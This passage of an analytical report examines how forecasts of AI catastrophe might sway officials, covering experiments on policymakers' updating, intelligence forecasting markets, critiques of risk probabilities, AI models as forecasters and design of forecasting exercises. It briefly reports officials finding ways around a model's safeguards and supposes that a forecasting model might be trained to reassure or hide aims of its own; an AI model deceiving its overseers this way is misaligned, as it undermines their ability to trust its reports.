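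Participants changed their estimates more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the result was. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six new studies of a school enrolment programme, a typical participant would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points instead of the 4.1 that correct reasoning would give, and the range they thought likely would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The policymakers' errors did not differ significantly from the researchers', but the study included so few policymakers that it could have missed a modest difference.

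An official who read AI forecasts the same way might respond more to a reassuring number than an alarming one. They might also remember a panel's median of 2% and forget how widely its members disagreed.

Officials may also respond too weakly to the size of a problem. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) showed US federal employees six invented programmes each and asked for the highest cost at which they would support each one. The programmes varied randomly in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and what kind of outcome they changed. The sample was 192 people from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

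Officials valued a programme with 10% more impact only about 3% more highly, an elasticity of 0.33. If their valuations had risen in proportion to impact, the elasticity would have been 1. Showing two programmes side by side raised it by 0.26, and a calculator that turned the total cost into a yearly cost per person raised it by 0.20. The calculator added no new facts, so the low elasticity was at least partly due to the difficulty of the arithmetic. Some officials may also have had good reasons to value a programme for something other than its impact.

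These figures give a rough idea of how a table of AI forecasts might affect officials. The expert panel's median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If officials responded to probabilities as these employees responded to impact, they would be willing to spend about 1.7 times as much on prevention for the fivefold higher risk, or about 2.6 times as much if they saw the two scenarios side by side.

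All three experiments gave officials information about what a programme had done or would do. A forecast of an AI catastrophe is instead a judgement about something that has never happened, so officials could reasonably trust it less. Researchers have paid little attention to that difference. *What policymakers want* (2026), an experiment on which kinds of evidence lead policymakers to recommend a programme, compares focus groups, correlations, before-and-after comparisons and randomised experiments, but does not include forecasts.

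### Mayors and tax letters

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether evidence changes policy. At a convention for newly elected mayors in 2016, they randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session. A presenter described studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes, and gave the mayors a template and a short written summary. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls.

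In the control group, 32% of towns sent reminders. Attending the session made a town about 10 percentage points more likely to send them, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Only 37.9% of invited mayors came, so inviting a mayor raised the likelihood by about 4 points on average. Tax officials in the town halls gave much the same answers as the mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

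This is the strongest evidence that informing officials can change what a government does. But some mayors may have acted because the session reminded them that such letters exist, rather than because the studies persuaded them. Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial, and a mayor can order them alone. A rule that delays the release of an AI model is expensive, angers powerful companies and usually needs the agreement of several agencies or a legislature.

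### Two minutes of training

National security officials constantly have to judge probabilities, and most do it badly. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries who were studying at four defence colleges. They made about 63,000 probability estimates, mostly on factual questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

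When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% scored worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% every time. Nearly all (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain on every answer. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. They were even more overconfident on the roughly 2,500 answers that were forecasts, though those questions may have been harder.

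Friedman then tested whether a short briefing could reduce overconfidence. Before answering the questions, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident, with a graph as evidence. Another 643 went straight to the questions. The briefed group scored 0.274 and the others 0.291, where lower is better. That is a useful gain from two minutes of reading, but the briefed officials still did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%. About 91% of the improvement came from being more cautious, so the briefing did little to help them tell true statements from false ones. Each official took the survey only once, so it is not known whether the effect lasted.

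Telling officials that they are too certain could change their estimates of AI risk for the wrong reason. An official might then raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 5% without having learned anything about AI. In Friedman's survey, statements that officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time, but this result can't be applied to catastrophes, because they are far rarer than true statements in a quiz.

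The wording of the question could also raise officials' estimates. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should have added up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions the sum averaged 110%, because people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Asking officials for the chance that AI will cause a disaster may therefore produce a higher estimate of the risk than asking for the chance that it won't and subtracting the answer from 100%.

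Formal procedures can instead make forecasters too cautious. Friedman describes an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence office, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Those analysts wrote for readers who could hold them to account, whereas the survey measured quick, private judgements. Training that makes people more cautious would have made the Canadian forecasts worse.

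### Forecasting inside government

From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded points on events such as a North Korean nuclear test, and the price of each outcome served as its forecast probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the agencies' traditional reports. Yet only an estimated 10 to 20 finished reports cited the forecasts, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

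Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials who knew the market or the tournament that IARPA sponsored alongside it. Sixty percent blamed bureaucratic politics. No office had the job of putting the forecasts to use. The National Intelligence Council took it on but then handed it back to IARPA, whose role is research, and the funding ran out in 2020. Analysts had little to gain from citing the market, and some managers may have feared a record of their mistakes. Fifty-six percent of interviewees also said policymakers were not interested in probabilities, and 48% said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. One former user of intelligence reports found them "interesting, but not immediately relevant", and an analyst had thought the market was a pastime for bored colleagues.

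The percentages are only a rough guide because they reflect the opinions of a small group whom the researchers found largely through their own contacts. It is still clear enough that government staff made the forecasts, decision-makers rarely saw them, and the interviewees wanted a senior champion who would ask for them. One interviewee proposed collecting examples of forecasts that had affected an important decision, which suggests that such examples were not well known. In 2022 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again.

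Perry World House contrasted the American attempt with Cosmic Bazaar, a British government project that it considered a success. Cosmic Bazaar launched in April 2020 and ranks civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies by the accuracy of their forecasts. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). That is only about eight each, and around 200 people took part regularly, so most participants had much less practice than the forecasters in the research tournaments.

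Cosmic Bazaar changed what some officials paid attention to. In October 2020, its forecasts about Mozambique suggested that the danger from jihadists was greater than the government had thought, which later proved true. Others in government then looked at the matter more closely, according to the longer copy of the article in a forum thread, *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*. The article does not describe any policy that changed as a result.

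INFER, a crowd-forecasting site that is now part of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has shared questions with Cosmic Bazaar. INFER aims to get forecasts to the right decision-makers, so most officials it serves would be reading forecasts made by other people. No decision appears to have been publicly traced to INFER. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* warns that forecasts may have little effect on the thinking of policymakers who had no part in making them.

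Members of the committee that sets US interest rates have regularly made their own economic forecasts for decades, and they soon find out what happened. *Policy by Committee* (Laarits, Matthies and colleagues, 2026) examined their forecasts and arguments from more than 40 years of meetings. Members held distinct and lasting views of what causes what in the economy, so they drew different conclusions from the same data. But the committee as a whole leaned towards the members whose views had fitted recent data best.

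This is mixed evidence that regular forecasting can bring officials together. The members continued to disagree despite constant feedback, but the committee could still learn by listening more to members who had been right. *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) likewise attributes disagreement on the committee mainly to different beliefs about how the economy works, and less to different forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that experts on AI's economic effects disagree for much the same reason.

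### When the view changes and the policy does not

Members of the interest-rate committee often disagree with a decision but seldom vote against it, so judging their beliefs by their votes would overstate how often they agree. Similarly, when an official's party or minister has taken a position on AI, the official's private estimate of the risk may rise a great deal before it affects anything they say or sign.

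Even an official who is free to act needs to know how high the risk must be before a measure is worth its cost. In the simplest case:

Threshold probability = cost of the measure / (loss from the disaster × share of the risk that the measure removes)

Suppose a safety rule costs $2 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 2 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 2%. An official whose estimate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, still has no reason to support the rule, while one whose estimate rises by only two-thirds, from 1.5% to 2.5%, should now support it.

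One of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed said that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether an event's probability is 20% or 40%. That is true of this safety rule, because both numbers are far above the threshold, but the difference between a 1% and a 3% risk would matter a great deal. Until someone works out a threshold, even officials who trust a forecast cannot tell whether it should change their decision.

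Fear of blame also makes officials hesitate. If the risk of a disaster really is 2%, an official who restricts the technology will probably never see the disaster, and critics will call the restriction pointless. An official who does nothing will probably escape criticism, because inaction would look obviously wrong only if the disaster happened, and by then someone else may hold the post.

Officials often have little time, and a forecast may not address the question they have. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by a forecasting practitioner, reports that senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at. A precise probability for one event is of little use to them at that stage. The Mozambique question helped because it pointed officials to a danger they had neglected. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* says a policy official has 15 minutes to read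 a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. It reports on a competition in which the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, supplied forecasts for five AI scenarios and entrants turned them into short policy papers. Such papers make forecasts easier to use, but officials still only read them.

### AI forecasts and AI orders

The best-known case of a senior official engaging with an AI forecast is that of JD Vance, the US vice president, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. Asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Nobody recorded what he thought before he read the scenario, so the interview does not show whether it changed his mind. His answer about a pause also depended on what China would do, which a better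 estimate of the danger would not settle.

A year later, the US government restricted two AI models within days of their release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), but argued that the government's reasoning was wrong.

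If the reports are right, officials acted on a finding about a particular system that people were already using. No published account of the order mentions a probability of catastrophe. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the government cited national security, but that Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the concern. Officials may therefore have had reasons that outsiders have not seen, including forecasts.

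The order also shows how much an official's response depends on their powers. The Commerce Department already controlled exports, so it could act within three days on a concern about foreign access. Turning the same finding into a general rule on AI safety would have been much harder because the rule would have needed a different legal basis. Officials may have chosen the measure because it was the one available to them, so the order is weak evidence of how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

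The expert panel made its forecasts of government restrictions shortly before the order. *AI 2027* had been public for more than a year, and the vice president had read it. Either could have made officials readier to act, but there is no evidence beyond the timing that either did. Stronger evidence would be a memo citing a forecast as a reason for the order, or a rule, written beforehand, that the government would step in once a risk passed a stated level.

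Within three days of the order, a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. They argued that it could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They objected to the order's effects, which they could have done however dangerous they thought the models were.

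## Are forecasts about AI reliable enough to deserve this influence?

Forecasts of what AI will do in the next year or two deserve some weight, because people can check them and learn which forecasters to trust. Nobody can yet check a probability of catastrophe by 2050, and rewording the question can change the answers enormously. Officials can use such a probability in policy arguments as evidence of what a forecaster believes, but not as a measurement of the danger.

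### No similar cases, theory or track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. A forecaster could justify such an estimate to a skeptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three are missing.

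An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on them would describe current systems, while people worry about future ones.

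Good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

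Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any forecaster's record could show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show which forecaster was better.

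However, they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, which lets luck hide the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, about 80,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 would be enough. So with effort, organisers could detect a habit of overestimating small risks. But passing such a test on floods and plane crashes would be little evidence that a forecaster can judge the risks of superintelligent AI.

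Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Recruitment for the 2022 tournament may have distorted the estimates in both directions. Co-organiser Ezra Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, but he also thinks the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join.

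The essay's other argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens particular companies and users, and it owes them reasons they could accept. "A forecaster with a good record thinks so" is a poor reason, even if the forecaster turns out to be right.

### Leaving the numbers out

Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that policy debates depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. He told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that congressional hearings on AI already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but that speakers rarely say how large. With published estimates, an official can say "I am much less worried than these people" and explain what they missed. He compares publishing such estimates to the surveys of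 inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s, although those forecasts can soon be checked against actual inflation.

Karger says that experts and superforecasters could both be wrong, and that the truth need not lie between their estimates. He suggests checking whether a decision depends on whose estimate is used. The $2 billion safety rule in the earlier example was worth its cost only if the risk was above 2%. If forecasters disagree over whether the risk is 0.3% or 3%, the choice depends on whom the official believes. If the rule cost $200 million, it would be worth its cost on either estimate.

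This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates. They disagree with many worried forecasters about expensive measures, since they oppose restricting AI development and think it would probably increase the risk. Hickman (2024) asks "by how much?" in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Her point is that they are also making a forecast, but without giving a number.

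Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, also thinks a crowd's changing forecasts are informative. In December 2021, soon after Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, its forecasters put the chance at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two days after a news outlet ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24. This reflects well on crowd forecasting, but the question resolved within eleven weeks, and forecasters had a visible crisis to follow.

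A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also argued that the danger from AI is hard to estimate separately from people's efforts to reduce it. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to divert it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecast of 1% could therefore mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but the forecaster expects people to deal with it. In the second case, an official who relaxed because of the forecast could push the risk above 1%.

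### A die with three hidden sides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that a single probability mixes up chance and ignorance. Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable probability of rolling one is 1/3. But the evidence guarantees a star on only one side in six, which gives a "Belief" of 1/6. It rules out a star on only two sides, which gives a "Plausibility" of 4/6. If C is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, N the strength of the evidence against it and I the remaining ignorance, the three add up to 1, and:

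Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

An expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance could mean very different things, as the table shows. In the last row, the expert is reporting a Belief but calling it a probability.

| What "25%" might mean | Evidence for (C) | Evidence against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert knows everything relevant, and most of it is reassuring | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
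| The expert knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 99.7% |
| The expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 100% |

Lohn applies this to the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which the skeptics' typical estimate was 0.1% and the concerned participants' was 25%. Both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if skeptics thought there was strong evidence against it and concerned participants thought there was hardly any evidence either way. In that case, they would do better to argue about the reasons for expecting safety. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too. Finding out would require asking each person how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and, separately, against it.

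Lohn acknowledges that the method has its own difficulties. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each treats the remaining 85% or 80% as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If each instead treats the remainder as evidence of safety, they partly contradict each other, and the result depends on how the contradiction is handled. One standard rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Another discards it and rescales what remains, which makes both figures 4.2%.

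If a rule is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds 2%, an official cannot decide whether to adopt it from a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may encourage stronger action, but almost any poorly understood danger would get a high figure. The two extra questions seem most useful when asked alongside a probability, as Lohn recommends.

### Very small numbers

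When members of the public answered in odds instead of percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to one in 30 million. Karger's account of that survey suggests that the odds format was not the only cause, because the organisers had also shown people the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events. When the organisers repeated the exercise without the rarest events, several people just chose the lowest number left on the list. They may have meant only "very unlikely", in which case neither figure is a good measure of what they believed.

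Comparing a risk with a known one can also improve a guess. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about one in 50,000. This is only one example, and Karger said in 2024 that researchers did not yet know whether such comparisons help on average.

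Thinking harder about a forecast does not reliably make it more accurate. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to consider them. A workshop on AI catastrophe asks people to consider such probabilities, so a skeptic's estimate could rise there without any new evidence.

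People also interpret small probabilities differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were no more than about a thousandth of hers.

### When the summary does not match the survey

In November 2025, the first report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the 23% was a forecast of a vote share. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the closest match at the end of 2030.

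A forecast of the panel's vote can be far from the forecaster's own probability of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if progress is slower. The best forecast of the vote share for "rapid" is then 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26%, more than twice the probability the forecaster gives to rapid progress.

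Critics pointed out the error online, and the institute corrected its report within weeks. But readers can't tell from the correction how respondents understood the question, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it. The institute had a sensible reason to ask about votes. It can count them in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid".

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that respondents could not choose a slower one. A report co-author replied that the phrase "best matching" covered slower futures too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The scenario question was one of 18, but it was among the few about how fast AI would advance overall.

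Good Judgment complained about a different summary in February 2026. A blog post on another of the panel's surveys had called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on AI forecasting, because they predicted an earlier date than other groups for AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench test. In the full report, many of those superforecasters had explained that an early win would mean little, because the test had many questions on weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps, and because with so many AI systems entering, one might win by luck. The blog post did mention that people disputed the milestone's significance, so it was incomplete rather than false. But someone who read only the dates would have thought the superforecasters were confident in AI, without learning that many of them doubted the test.

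### Does skill at forecasting world events carry over to AI?

Superforecasters earned the name mostly on geopolitical questions. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who did trust the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The results of the 2022 tournament have since weakened that advice, because the experts were more accurate on AI questions and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Knowing the field seems to help people forecast its next year. Epoch AI found that a group it loosely describes as junior AI professionals predicted 2025 scores on tests of AI research skills fairly well.

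Hickman would use such records to decide whom to believe. If AI progress keeps surprising someone, she argues, people should be slower to trust them when they dismiss AI as hype. That is reasonable for claims about what AI can do. But Karger thinks it is "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who is right about the long run. The start of an exponential curve can look much like a flat line. The tournament's short-term results later supported his view, since forecasters' accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried they were about AI.

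Narayanan and Kapoor accept milestone forecasts as a guide to lower-stakes policy, such as preparing for economic disruption, but they warn that precise questions can be too narrow. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Parity meant performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought such a weak definition made the forecast nearly useless for policy.

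### AI models as forecasters

AI models now forecast short-term events about as well as the best human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported earlier ForecastBench results in which superforecasters had a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the difference between superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI could easily have been chance (p = 0.41). Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

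Contests on Metaculus gave similar results. In spring 2026, 173 AI systems competed there on 297 questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best systems by 1.25 points per question, too little to rule out chance (p = 0.247). By summer the gap had almost closed. A few top superforecasters no longer felt confident they could beat the AI systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

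Rankings can overstate how well AI systems forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that placed 33rd in a Metaculus competition with 1,130 human entrants, putting it in the top 3%. Among people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it was 33rd of 54.

Some of the accuracy of AI systems may also come from human forecasts. ForecastBench takes some questions from public forecasting sites and gives the AI the current market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August 2026, 442 entrants had done worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median had not reliably beaten it either, so copying the price is a sensible strategy. But an AI system has no comparable price to copy for catastrophe by 2050, because traders would have to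 wait decades for a payout and might not survive to collect it.

Most of the questions behind these results resolved within weeks or months. Like superforecasters, AI models have therefore not shown skill at judging rare events decades away.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' own estimates of catastrophic risk. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads what it finds and submits new probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute uses the four models that score highest on an index of general AI ability, with only one from each model family, and reports the median of their forecasts. At launch, the four models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

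The table compares their first forecasts with the human experts' answers to similar questions a few months earlier. "Catastrophe" here means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity.

| Event | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
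| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models also forecast the best score on the ability index six months later. They then estimated the risk again, assuming a high score that they had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. The human panel's estimates differed far more between slow and rapid progress, but those scenarios covered several years.

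AIRO has some advantages for judging disputes between skeptics and people worried about AI. The models have no careers to protect, and they answer the same questions every week without tiring. Researchers could also put a question to fresh copies of a model in many wordings and measure how much the wording matters, which is slow and expensive with people.

But the models are not independent of the human debate, since they can find the expert panel's forecasts online and people wrote much of their training text. All four came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which both have a commercial interest in how governments see the risk. At least one does not simply repeat its maker's views, since Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest estimate for 2050 (1.5%), while the company's chief executive has given one of the highest. The highest of the four models' estimates was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. With so few models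 and such a wide range, replacing one could move the median noticeably even if nothing in the world had changed.

It is also odd to ask AI how dangerous AI is. A worried person could suspect that a developer had trained its model to be reassuring or, in the worst case, that the model was hiding aims of its own. A skeptic could dismiss the 6% as a repetition of alarming things people write online. Good Judgment, which has a business reason to doubt AI models, has not found them to be as good as superforecasters in its client work and always keeps people involved.

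Officials may have a more practical objection. Karger says policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from an online crowd, and much easier to rely on analysts who explain what could cause an event. They could resist a number from an AI model for the same reason. AIRO's explanations may therefore be more useful to them than its percentages, because an official can check a reason without trusting the model that gave it.

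## How should a forecasting exercise for officials and skeptics be designed and tested?

In a useful exercise, people would write down their estimate of the risk, and how particular results would change it, before any of those results arrived. Public opponents in the AI debate have tried parts of this, but mostly on how capable AI will become and hardly at all on how dangerous it is. Nobody appears to have tested a full version on officials. A trial would need about 63 people in each group to detect a moderate effect and about 390 in each to detect a small one.

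### An exercise, step by step

The organisers start by choosing about ten questions. In 2023, skeptics and concerned participants mostly cared about different results, so each side could supply half of them, as long as both accept the rules for every question and agree on who will apply them. Insisting that every question suit both sides equally can lead to questions about peripheral matters. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a joint test of rival theories of consciousness, warns of this problem when researchers look for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction.

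The list should include both milestones and incidents, and several questions should resolve within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests looking for "red and green flags", unlikely events that would greatly change one side's mind. Most of these events will not happen, but including them requires a skeptic to state what would be alarming.

Participants then privately record the probability they give to a defined catastrophe, the range they consider reasonable and whether they support a specific policy. For each question, they also estimate the chance of a "yes" and what they would put the risk at after a "yes" and after a "no". Suppose an official puts the risk at 1%, gives an incident a 20% chance and would move to 3% if it happened. To be consistent, the official must move to 0.5% if it doesn't happen, and organisers should query any other answer. Organisers should also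 ask about a few combinations of answers, which the 2023 project left out.

Participants exchange reasons only after that. Each person talks to someone who disagrees, and has to summarise that person's view accurately before replying to it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another, so this may take more than one conversation. A template would help, a lesson that a commenter on *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* drew from a 2019 contest for teams made up of people who disagreed. The contest took a lot of work to coordinate, and many teams dropped out.

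After the discussion, everyone revises their answers in private. When a question resolves, the organisers send out the result and the scores and ask for the risk estimate again. They should get the new estimate before reminding people what they had committed to, then show them the commitment and let them explain any difference, so that the organisers can tell whether people forgot the commitment or changed their minds.

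People should also be free to revise their forecasts early. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes predictions for 2026 that a forecaster made on January 14 and, by the next month, thought were much too conservative about software engineering.

### What a written commitment adds, and how people escape it

A written record prevents participants from misremembering their forecasts in their own favour, as many of Tetlock's experts did. It also makes it harder for them to decide afterwards that a result was never relevant. If the official in the example moves from 1% to 2% after the incident, which is half the promised change, the official would have to explain the difference. There may be a good reason, such as a new safeguard.

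Vague rules make it easy for participants to dispute whether a milestone has been reached. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's AI must be improving at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause of the acceleration. In November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's new report on the company that it already had.

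*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's best estimate that progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes values above and below the threshold. A rule specifying whose estimate counts, and whether a best guess is enough, would have left less room for dispute.

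Participants can also reject the source of the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. These are fair reasons for caution, so participants should agree beforehand whose tests they will accept and what happens if a company withholds details.

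A warning sign commits only the people who agreed to treat it as one. After AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, called it "the single challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign", in a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026). But neither side in the 2023 project had agreed to treat a famous proof as a warning sign.

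### A bet on ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, has made one such commitment. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which he wrote with Miles Brundage, sets out a bet between them dated December 30, 2024. Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

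Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They will choose the judges together and give them broad discretion. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work would be enough to build one. They softened the mathematics task after a mathematician raised concerns.

The odds are better evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if he is more than 91% likely to win, while Marcus would come out ahead with a 10% chance. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, though only 54 took part. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

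The bet has a year left, and neither man appears to have conceded. The result will not show whether either has changed his mind about catastrophe, because the terms cover only what AI can do. Marcus already worries about rapid progress without matching progress on alignment.

### Two camps that could not find a near-term disagreement

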